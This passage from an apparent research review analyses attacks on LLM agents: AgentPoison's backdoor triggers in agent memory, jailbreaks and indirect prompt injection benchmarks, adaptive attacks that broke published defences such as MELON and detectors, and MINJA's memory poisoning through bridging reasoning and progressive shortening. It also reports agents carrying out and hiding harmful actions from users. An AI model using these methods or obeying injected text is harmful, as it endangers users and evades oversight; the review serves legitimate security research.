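Chen and colleagues attacked three existing agents. Agent-Driver plans the movements of a self-driving car, a ReAct agent answers questions from the StrategyQA dataset by alternating between reasoning and looking things up, and EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records. The researchers ran each agent with GPT-3.5 and with Llama 3, pairing each model with embedders trained in two different ways, for twelve setups in all.

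They measured three success rates. Retrieval success is the share of tests in which every retrieved example was poisoned. This is a strict standard, chosen because some agents pick the most relevant of the retrieved examples, so that a single clean one could defeat the attack. Action success is the share of those cases in which the agent then produced the target action. The last measure, which they call end-to-end success, is the share of all tests that ended in the final harmful effect. What counts as an action or an effect varied:

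| Agent | Target action | Final harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | Plans a sudden stop | The planned path over three seconds differs too much from the correct one |
| ReAct | Repeats a planted remark in its reasoning | Gives a wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent | States in its reasoning that it will delete a patient's data | Issues a command to delete data |

The averages over each agent's four setups were:

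| Agent | Tests | Retrieval success | Action success after retrieval | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 250 | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| ReAct | 229 | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| EHRAgent | 100 | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

Chen and colleagues report overall averages of 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the target action and 62.6% end to end. The average attack success rate of over 80% in the abstract matches the retrieval figure, so it measures how often the poisoned examples reached the prompt rather than how often the agent did harm.

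The averages also combine very different results across models. When EHRAgent used GPT-3.5, over 90% of successful retrievals led to the target action. With Llama 3, the figure was 21.5% for one embedder and 7.7% for the other. Llama 3 also completed only 33–38% of ordinary health-record tasks before any attack, so it may simply have been worse at following examples of any kind.

Performance without the trigger changed little in most setups. The researchers report an average accuracy loss of 0.74 percentage points, which matches their results if gains count as zero. With the gains included, the average change is almost zero. The largest loss was four points, for the ReAct agent with Llama 3.

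### Why the success rates do not multiply

The reported end-to-end success rate of 62.6% must include cases that skipped a stage. If the harmful effect could happen only after the target action, and the target action only after successful retrieval, the end-to-end rate could be no higher than the product of the other two rates, 0.812 × 0.594, or about 48%.

Some of these may be cases of partial retrieval. A prompt with one clean example and several poisoned ones counts as a retrieval failure, but the poisoned ones can still mislead the model.

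The agent can also cause the harmful effect without the target action. In the EHRAgent setup where only 7.7% of successful retrievals led to the target action, 68.9% of all tests ended in the harmful effect. Retrieval failed in 3.3% of tests, so in at least 58% of tests the agent retrieved only poisoned examples and caused the harmful effect without the target action. Either the agent often issued the deletion command without first announcing it, or the scoring was looser than the definition suggests.

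For the ReAct agent, a more ordinary explanation is that the harmful effect is a wrong or unhelpful answer, which the agent often gave even without an attack. In one Llama 3 setup, BadChain, a rival attack in the study, achieved full retrieval in 1.2% of tests and never produced the target action, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. Without any attack, the same agent answered only 51.0% of questions correctly, so mistakes it would have made anyway could account for all of BadChain's measured success.

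AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate was 72.5% in that setup. If that rate includes the agent's ordinary mistakes, a fairer estimate of the attack's effect is the increase over the agent's normal error rate of 49.0%, or about 24 percentage points. Across the four ReAct setups, the increase ranges from 20 to 30 points. The attack clearly had an effect, but a much smaller one than a success rate of around 70% implies.

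In the driving tests with Llama 3, by contrast, end-to-end success was 55–59%, lower than the product of the retrieval and action success rates (74–77%). Many planned stops evidently did not change the car's path enough to count as dangerous, as one would expect if the car was already moving slowly.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) uses a stricter measure of success for a different attack on agent memory. The researchers run each task twice, once with an empty memory and no attack, and once with the forged content in place. They count a success only if the agent behaves safely in the clean run and takes the attacker's action in the poisoned one. This excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway. They decline to compare their success rate with AgentPoison's, partly because the two studies measure success differently.

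### The stated poison rate

Chen and colleagues write that they poisoned less than 0.1% of each store, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) repeats the figure. It holds for two of the three agents:

| Agent | Entries in the store | Poisoned entries | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| ReAct | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| EHRAgent | About 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

Even one poisoned entry in EHRAgent's store would exceed the stated limit, since one in 700 is 0.14%. The original EHRAgent started with four examples. The researchers added 700 because almost every attack they tried worked well against such a small store. A percentage is a poor measure of the attacker's effort here. Two entries were enough to attack EHRAgent, and an agent that has just started work may have so few real examples that a couple of bad ones dominate.

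The researchers also report an average retrieval success of 62.0% with a single poisoned entry. They count a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved example is poisoned, so one entry can succeed only when the agent retrieves one example at a time. Most agent designs retrieve several, so the model would also see clean examples, which could weaken the poisoned entry's influence.

### Comparison with other attacks

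The study compares AgentPoison with four earlier methods. One is GCG, the gradient-based jailbreak. AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The Corpus Poisoning Attack (CPA) writes texts that a retriever will return for many different queries. BadChain puts examples with a trigger and a false reasoning step into the prompt. Averaged over the twelve setups, the results were:

| Method | Retrieval success | Action success after retrieval | End-to-end success | Loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
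|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 50% | 39% | 2.7 |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 48% | 44% | 5.1 |
| CPA | 58% | 47% | 49% | 6.0 |
| BadChain | 27% | 47% | 42% | 3.9 |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 59% | 63% | 0.0 |

AgentPoison had the highest end-to-end success rate in eleven of the twelve setups. In the other, which used EHRAgent with Llama 3 and one of the embedders, CPA reached 72.1% and AgentPoison 65.6%.

AgentPoison's main advantage is in retrieval, which the other methods were not designed for. GCG and AutoDAN attack a model directly, and BadChain assumes that its examples are already in the prompt. Chen and colleagues optimised GCG only for the target action, but they added a retrieval goal to AutoDAN, which performed badly without one. The comparison is good evidence that an attack on a retrieving agent has to get its text retrieved, but weaker evidence about which method best misleads a model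 once that text is in the prompt.

CPA does target retrieval, so it is the closest rival to AgentPoison. Unlike AgentPoison, it does not separate triggered requests from ordinary ones, so the agent also retrieves its poisoned entries when the trigger is absent. This lowers accuracy on ordinary requests by six points, which might alert an operator.

AgentPoison caused the agent to retrieve exclusively poisoned examples four times as often as GCG did, but its end-to-end success rate was only 1.6 times as high. The harmful effects can also occur without an attack, so part of every method's score is probably background error, which the study does not subtract.

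### Perplexity filtering and rephrasing

Both defences in the study act on the user's request before retrieval. A perplexity filter rejects requests that a language model finds too surprising, since many optimised triggers look like gibberish. Rephrasing asks a model to rewrite the whole request in other words, which may remove the trigger. Chen, Xiang and colleagues, in *AGENTPOISON*, the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, give full results for both. Here they stand beside the undefended results for GPT-3.5 with a contrastive embedder, one trained to place matching texts close together:

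| Agent | Defence | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | None | 80.0% | 56.8% | 91.1% |
| | Perplexity filter | 72.3% | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| | Rephrasing | 78.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| ReAct | None | 65.5% | 58.6% | 65.7% |
| | Perplexity filter | 59.6% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| | Rephrasing | 94.4% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| EHRAgent | None | 98.9% | 58.3% | 72.9% |
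| | Perplexity filter | 74.5% | 59.6% | 70.2% |
| | Rephrasing | 34.0% | 17.0% | 75.1% |

The perplexity filter was a poor defense against AgentPoison. It lowered the attack's end-to-end success by about ten points on Agent-Driver and not at all on the other agents, and it reduced Agent-Driver's ordinary accuracy by 17 points. The same filter cut GCG's end-to-end success on Agent-Driver from 37.8% to 4.6%, so the coherence term seems to help AgentPoison's triggers pass as normal text.

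Rephrasing worked much better on EHRAgent, reducing end-to-end attack success from 58.3% to 17.0% without reducing accuracy. The paper's main text describes the trigger as resilient to both defences, but the table there covers only the other two agents. The EHRAgent result is in an appendix.

EHRAgent's trigger was only two tokens long, and a model rewriting a medical query may well have dropped those tokens as irrelevant. In another test, the researchers rephrased only the trigger, preserving its meaning, and the attack still had an end-to-end success rate of 50.0% on EHRAgent. An operator who uses a model to rewrite requests should therefore tell it to remove irrelevant material as well as change the wording.

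In the table, rephrasing raised retrieval success on the ReAct agent from 65.5% to 94.4%, which is hard to explain because rephrasing should, if anything, make the trigger less exact. The defended and undefended runs may have used different settings, so small differences between them mean little.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested defences against AgentPoison on several models and also found perplexity filtering weak on EHRAgent, where attack success often stayed near its maximum. The paper proposes a method for repairing poisoned memory that worked best on EHRAgent. The ReAct agent was harder to protect.

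### Later tests and the criticism of write access

Later researchers mostly objected to the access that AgentPoison assumes. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker often has no privileged access to the memory or to other users' queries, and can only send queries and read the answers. Dash and colleagues likewise list direct memory access among the strong assumptions that limit how far earlier threat models apply to real deployments. Dong and colleagues got an agent to store malicious records through ordinary queries, and by 2026 attackers in other studies needed only a document that the agent would read.

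Gowda found that earlier reproductions of AgentPoison had tested it with queries that lacked the trigger. In Gowda's own tests, such queries retrieved a poisoned entry 25% of the time, while queries with the trigger did so every time. These rates are not directly comparable with the 81.2% that Chen and colleagues report, because Gowda counts a success when at least one retrieved entry is poisoned.

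The 25% figure also suggests that triggered and ordinary requests can be much less cleanly separated than in the picture of points on opposite sides of the space. It does not measure how often unrelated requests would retrieve poison, because Gowda's plain queries were ones the attacker was targeting.

*MemPoison* tested AgentPoison on newer memory systems, using agents for personal, medical and financial tasks. Each agent's memory held 2,000 harmless entries, and the researchers normally introduced one poisoned entry through a single interaction. On a plain retrieval store, AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate was 43–72%. With LangMem and Mem0, which use a model to select and rewrite what they save, the rate was 0–2%.

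AgentPoison depends on the exact wording of its entries, because the trigger determines where they lie in the embedding space. A system that summarises an entry before saving it can easily lose that wording. An attacker with direct write access could bypass the summariser and store the entry unchanged. The near-zero results therefore show how much the attack relies on that access, but not that Mem0 or LangMem would stop the attack as Chen and colleagues defined it.

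## 2024 to 2026: black-box jailbreaks and prompt injection

BadAgent requires control over a model's training, and AgentPoison requires write access to an agent's store. Most attackers have neither and can only supply text that the model reads while it works. The attacker may be the user, who wants the agent to break its rules, for instance by drafting a fraudulent letter. It may also be a third party, such as the sender of an invoice that the office assistant reads while serving an honest user.

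Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use the same wording tricks, but an attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice does not know what the user asked the agent to do. The attacker has one advantage, which is that safety training teaches models to refuse requests that look harmful, and an injected instruction to change an account number can look like ordinary office work.

### Grades of black-box access

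"Black-box" covers attackers with very different means:

| Access | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Send one text, often without seeing the result | Emailing an invoice to the office assistant |
| Many attempts with feedback | Read each reply and revise the text | Using the assistant directly |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model was to produce each token | Using an API that returns these scores |
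| Surrogate model | Develop the attack on a similar model | Downloading an open model |
| Knowledge of the defence | Design the text to get past a particular filter | Reading the filter's published description |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats attackers who see token scores separately from those who see only finished text. Token scores can show an attacker which of two failed attempts came closer to working, while the text of a refusal reads the same whether the model was 99.9% or 90% likely to give it.

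The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat, a technology news site, cited an example from the February 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would reach 98% after 20 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was only 78.6%. Injections evidently succeeded quickly in some test cases and kept failing in others, so a rate per attempt can't be converted into a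 long-run rate without knowing how successes are distributed across test cases.

An attacker who gets only one attempt at the victim may have tested many others elsewhere first. The sender of a malicious invoice could open an account with the same assistant, practise on it, and email only the version that worked. The main obstacle is that the victim's copy may have different instructions, tools or filters.

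### How attackers find the wording

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, describe a jailbreak as a transformation T of a request that the model would normally refuse:

P_jailbreak = T(P_harmful)

The attack succeeds if the model's reply to P_jailbreak gives the attacker what P_harmful asked for. A judge has to compare the reply with P_harmful, because P_jailbreak may look quite different and a model can answer it fully without producing anything the attacker wanted.

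The survey compares 34 attacks. Six need full access to a model's internals, and three use a surrogate model alongside queries to the target. The other 25 need only ordinary queries, and ten of those don't use the target's replies to improve the attack text.

The attacks differ in how they find their wording. Many rely on human strategy, such as giving the request a legitimate-looking purpose or building up to it over a conversation. Some use a second language model to write and refine the prompt, while others make small changes to its surface form or mutate a set of templates. Others exploit gaps in training, such as languages the model can use but in which it has seen few safety examples. The rest use token scores or gradients to search for wording that produces a harmful reply.

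A surrogate model is useful for gradient methods. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimise a text of only 20 tokens. A company that hosts a closed model does not provide its gradients and might well notice that much traffic. An attacker can run the search privately on a downloaded model, which needs only computing time, and then try the finished text on a closed model.

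Attacks can transfer between models because developers train their models on overlapping text and teach them to follow instructions in similar ways, so different models may share weaknesses. But transfer is unreliable. Mia and colleagues note that gradient attacks may transfer less well to models with different architectures or tokenizers, or with stronger safety training.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. They took 2,679 successful attacks that people had written during a public competition and reran them on 15 models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, 25–64% worked on weaker models, 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time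 on every other model.

Attacks that work on a strong model tend to work on many others, whereas a simple trick is often enough for a weak one. An attacker may therefore gain more by developing attacks on the most robust model they can query than on an open model. People wrote these attacks, so the results don't measure how well GCG's optimised texts transfer.

### Refusal in chat and refusal in tool use

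By 2024, leading chatbots usually refused plainly harmful requests. Two benchmarks published that October tested whether the same models still refused when they had tools.

AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The tasks need several tool calls in the right order, so the benchmark tests whether an agent remains competent after a jailbreak as well as whether it complies. Leading models often complied without any jailbreak. Simple, reusable jailbreak templates raised compliance further, and the agents could still carry out the steps. Mia and colleagues point out that AgentHarm is limited to English, uses custom tools and leaves out multi-turn attacks.

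In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar and colleagues tested agents on 100 harmful tasks that someone might carry out through a browser. They found that models which refused a request as chatbots would pursue it as agents. After people reworded the requests, an agent using GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one using OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. These figures count attempts, whether or not the agent succeeded.

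A likely reason is that developers had mainly used conversations to teach models to refuse, with a user asking for something and the model answering in prose. An agent's prompt is full of tool descriptions, web pages and earlier actions, and its output may be a single click. An agent also works in steps, which can each look harmless on their own. To produce the fraudulent letter, for example, the office assistant might open a template, look up an address and fill in an amount.

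Dziemian and colleagues found the opposite in their competition, where coding agents were harder to attack than other tool-using agents. They suggest a similar explanation, that coding transcripts may have resembled safety training data.

The 2024 figures do not apply to current models, which developers also train on agent tasks. Anthropic reports that in its cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

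### Safe answers after unsafe plans

In September 2026 Mia and colleagues tried nine established jailbreaks on an agent whose final responses came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used 50 harmful requests for each attack, so one success moves a score by two percentage points:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 76% |
| CodeChameleon | 62% |
| DeepInception | 42% |
| TAP | 40% |
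| Cipher | 40% |
| PAIR | 22% |
| Jailbroken | 22% |
| ICA | 2% |
| GCG | 0% |

The average is 34%. In a separate test, the same agent gave harmful help on only 2.5% of plainly worded harmful requests. The tests used different requests, so the gap is approximate, but it is large enough to show that refusing a direct request is weak evidence that an agent will refuse a disguised one.

The Prompt Guard filter reduced the success rate of all nine attacks to 0%, but it also rejected all 250 harmless requests, which made the agent useless.

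The researchers also used a second small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which chose the agent's tools and took part in the tests of plainly worded requests. The results for the nine attacks cover only Llama. Neither model is close to the strongest commercial models, so the rates are weak evidence of how those would perform.

A further experiment is more informative about agents in general. It used requests from AgentHarm and three other attacks, and it examined the agent's plans and memory as well as its answers. Of these three, AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, TRACE breaks a harmful goal into smaller tasks and revises them using feedback, and MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) plants records in memory through ordinary queries. Self-Eval is one of the defences tested against the attacks.

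| Condition | Unsafe final responses | Unsafe plans | Unsafe memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | – |
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 35.1% | – |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | – |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% | – |
| MINJA | 17.3% | – | 93.2% |
| MINJA with Self-Eval | 0% | – | 95.7% |

Under TRACE, the agent's answers were slightly safer than with no attack, but almost all of its plans became unsafe. Self-Eval removed every unsafe answer but did not improve the plans or the memory. Unsafe plans matter because an agent can send an email or run a command before it writes its final answer, and a later refusal does not undo that action.

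The final-response percentages are all consistent with a test of 52 requests. If that was the test's size, TRACE and no attack differ by a single request, and MINJA added only two unsafe answers. The rise in unsafe plans is far too large to be due to chance.

The intermediate figures are harder to interpret as measures of harm. The judge model rated 75% of the agent's task-related tool interactions as unsafe even with no attack, but only 61% under AgenticRed. The requests were themselves harmful, so a search about one of them could count as unsafe even if the agent eventually refused. The memory figure mainly confirms that MINJA planted the intended content. The experiment is good evidence that final answers can hide what happened earlier, but not that nine in ten TRACE runs would have caused real damage.

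### When an injection is a jailbreak

Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. The prohibited effect can occur at any stage, as text, a reasoning step, a stored memory or a tool call, so a forbidden memory entry counts even if the agent has not yet acted on it.

The rule excludes some damaging third-party attacks from the jailbreak category. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Assistants are normally allowed to mark emails as read, so unless a policy forbids it here, this is an injection but not a jailbreak.

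### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) became a standard test of third-party attacks. It combines 97 user tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Each case places the attacker's text in a tool's output, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than a quarter of cases. The agents also failed many ordinary tasks without an attack, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was not capable enough to carry them out.

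A fixed list of attacks becomes a poor test once developers know it, because they can adjust a defence until those attacks stop working. To measure how misleading such tests can be, Nasr and colleagues designed an attack for each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

Their attacks repeat a cycle. A program proposes some candidate texts, runs them against the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better candidates. In the version they used for most agent tests, a language model suggests changes to the most promising texts. The results on defences against injection included:

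| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
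| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Scores for different defences are not strictly comparable because the researchers followed each original study's test procedure.

In the attack on the detectors, the attacker received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. An outsider would rarely get the score from a working product, but many detectors can be downloaded, so an attacker can practise on a private copy.

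The attack on another defence, MELON, shows how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user, and MELON raises an alarm. When the researchers searched for attack texts without using any knowledge of this design, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, because the search happened to find texts that took effect only in the normal run. When they gave the search full details of MELON, it found ways to make the text behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

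The researchers assumed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. These rates therefore don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed in a set number of attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a filter that fails 90% of the time under these conditions may still stop careless attackers.

People in a contest with more than 500 participants did even better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison shows that automated tests miss some weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence of how well the average participant did.

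### Public competitions

Two large competitions gathered attacks on agents from the public. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran both, with support from AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues report on the second.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
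| Attackers studied | Users and third parties | Third parties |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the 2025 competition, participants tried to make agents violate policies, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect ones 36.8%. The two types of attack covered different mixes of scenarios, which may explain some of the difference. The results are still consistent with the idea that models are better at refusing a user's request than at ignoring malicious instructions in tool output.

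The average success rate over both routes was 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The organisers calculated their rate per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. Treating 12.7% as the chance that a single message succeeds would overestimate that chance nearly fourfold.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and reran them on 19 models. The agents violated policy on 20–60% of target behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most models approached 100% with ten. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of attacks known to work on some model. Someone starting from nothing would probably need many more attempts.

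The second competition set a harder goal. The agent had to carry out the harmful action without revealing it in its final response. The organisers reasoned that users usually read only the final response, even when a log of the agent's actions is available.

Averaged over all scenarios, success rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 37 scenarios exclude four from an opening round. If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly and every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Its weaknesses were evidently concentrated in particular situations, as with the Opus 4.6 figures in the system card.

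These success rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the agent hides the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid it only 24% of the time, so it must have carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its reported success rate. An alert user could have noticed most of these actions, though perhaps too late to stop a payment.

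Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks, since they did not study attackers who adapt over several turns. They point out that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day, so even a low rate can matter.

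Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off so that they could be compared fairly with models that lack it. The researchers tested Kimi K2 both ways and found it somewhat more robust with reasoning, as rerun attacks succeeded 30% of the time with it and 35% without. The evidence from 2025 was mixed, with reasoning helping Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

Nearly the same attack could succeed in many scenarios. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All presented the interaction as a simulation with its own controls. Since a single approach can work on models from several companies, the researchers argue for limiting what an agent can do with untrusted text, as well as training models to resist it.

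The two competitions do not show whether models improved from one to the next, because the competitions used different scenarios and definitions of success, and one counted sessions while the other counted attempts.

### System cards and other results from 2026

Developers now publish injection results for their own models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Opus 4.6. Together with the figures from VentureBeat, it shows how much the setting and the number of attempts affect a score:

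| Model | Setting | Trials | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 attempt | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 148 cases | 80.4% | 7.4% |
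| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 148 cases | 0.7% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, but most succeeded in the browser. A company could not have predicted the browser result from the coding result alone.

Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was a large improvement. Attackers succeeded in one of 148 browser cases, and in none with safeguards on. Zero successes in 148 cases is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. In the computer-use tests, attackers made only single attempts, which are the easiest to withstand.

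Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a success rate for adaptive injections in coding of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which would make the model extremely robust. It could also be the share of individual attempts that worked, in which case an attacker would have a 56% chance of breaking a given scenario within 200 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on either reading.

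Anthropic's tests of its own models have some outside support. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. These results predate the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

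Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models from other companies. In November 2026 it put the chance of a single jailbreak attempt obtaining help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. These tests measure safeguards against a user who seeks dangerous help, not tool use, and the 2024 benchmarks suggest that the rates may differ for an agent with a browser or a shell.

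Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has been harder to attack through the material an agent works with. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* places attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company, an AI security firm with an interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on that model. If this is right, Gemini 4 Carbon has a perfect score on every other known benchmark, much as defences that later failed against adaptive attacks had near-perfect scores against AgentDojo's fixed ones.

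## 2025: poisoning memory through ordinary queries

A jailbreak typed into a chat normally affects only the attacker's own session. But if the agent saves that session in a memory it uses for everyone, the attacker's text can influence its work for other people. In March 2025, Dong and colleagues built MINJA (memory injection attack), which exploits this shared memory. The attacker only needs to be able to send requests and read the replies, whereas AgentPoison requires write access to the memory and a trigger.

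The attacker chooses two terms in advance. For a hospital's records agent, these could be the ID numbers of two patients, A and B. When a doctor later asks about A, the attacker wants the agent to look up B and present the result as A's. The doctor might then prescribe a drug based on the wrong person's records.

### How the agent writes the malicious record

The agent saves each request together with the reasoning it produced. An attacker controls the request but not the reasoning, and an ordinary question about one subject gives the agent no reason to look up another.

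MINJA fills this gap with bridging steps, which are one or two lines of reasoning that give a plausible but false justification for using B's data, such as a change in how the hospital files A's records. To get the agent to write them, the attacker adds an indication prompt to an ordinary question about A, which presents the false justification as background information. The agent accepts it, repeats it at the start of its reasoning and then answers the question for B.

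The saved record is not yet very useful, because the attacker's extra text makes its request look unlike a doctor's. The attacker therefore asks the question again several times, cutting part of the indication prompt each time, which Dong and colleagues call progressive shortening. On each pass the agent can retrieve the record it has just saved and copy the reasoning, so the false reason survives while the text that introduced it disappears. The final record has the form

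(a_A, [b_A→B, R_B])

where a_A is an ordinary question about A, b_A→B stands for the bridging steps, and R_B is the reasoning that answers the same question for B.

The attack needs no trigger because a doctor who asks about A has to name A. The malicious record also names A and reads like a normal question, so a similarity search is likely to find it. However, the attack affects only requests that mention the chosen term, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each new victim.

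Progressive shortening helps the attack, but the attack can work without it. In a test on three pairs of drugs, leaving it out lowered the injection success rate from 93.3% to 75.6% and the share of later requests that went wrong from 87.8% to 82.2%.

### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent, which AgentPoison had also targeted, on two sets of hospital records. They also attacked RAP, a shopping agent, and a question-answering agent that they built themselves. Each row below averages nine pairs of terms:

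| Agent and data | Model | What the attacker swaps | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | One drug for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | A right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |
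| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | A right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success, the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the false reasoning, averaged 98.2% overall. Attack success, the share of later victim requests for which it did so, averaged 76.8%. Multiplying the two rates would count failed injections twice, because the researchers measured attack success after the attacker had sent every question, including those that failed.

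Attack success varied widely between pairs, from 43% to 77% for pairs of patients and from 30% to 100% for the question-answering agent with GPT-4o, which had only ten test questions per pair.

Both rates measure the agent's reasoning rather than harm, and users would notice some of the results. The attack on the question-answering agent shifts the answer four letters along the alphabet, so a question with options A to D can get the answer F. In one shopping example, the user asks for a child's toothbrush and the agent buys floss picks. Swapping one patient's records for another's is more dangerous because the wrong records can look entirely plausible, but this attack also had the lowest success rate.

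On requests that did not mention the victim term, performance changed by less than two percentage points for EHRAgent and RAP but fell by ten points for the question-answering agent. The reported losses for that agent are identical for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in all nine pairs, so one set may be a copying error.

The attack takes many requests. For each pair of patients, the attacker used 15 questions and sent each one five times, first with the full indication prompt and then with four shorter versions. EHRAgent saves everything, so its memory could have held 75 records from the attacker and only 54 legitimate ones. AgentPoison needed only two poisoned entries against the same agent.

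### Which agents share a memory

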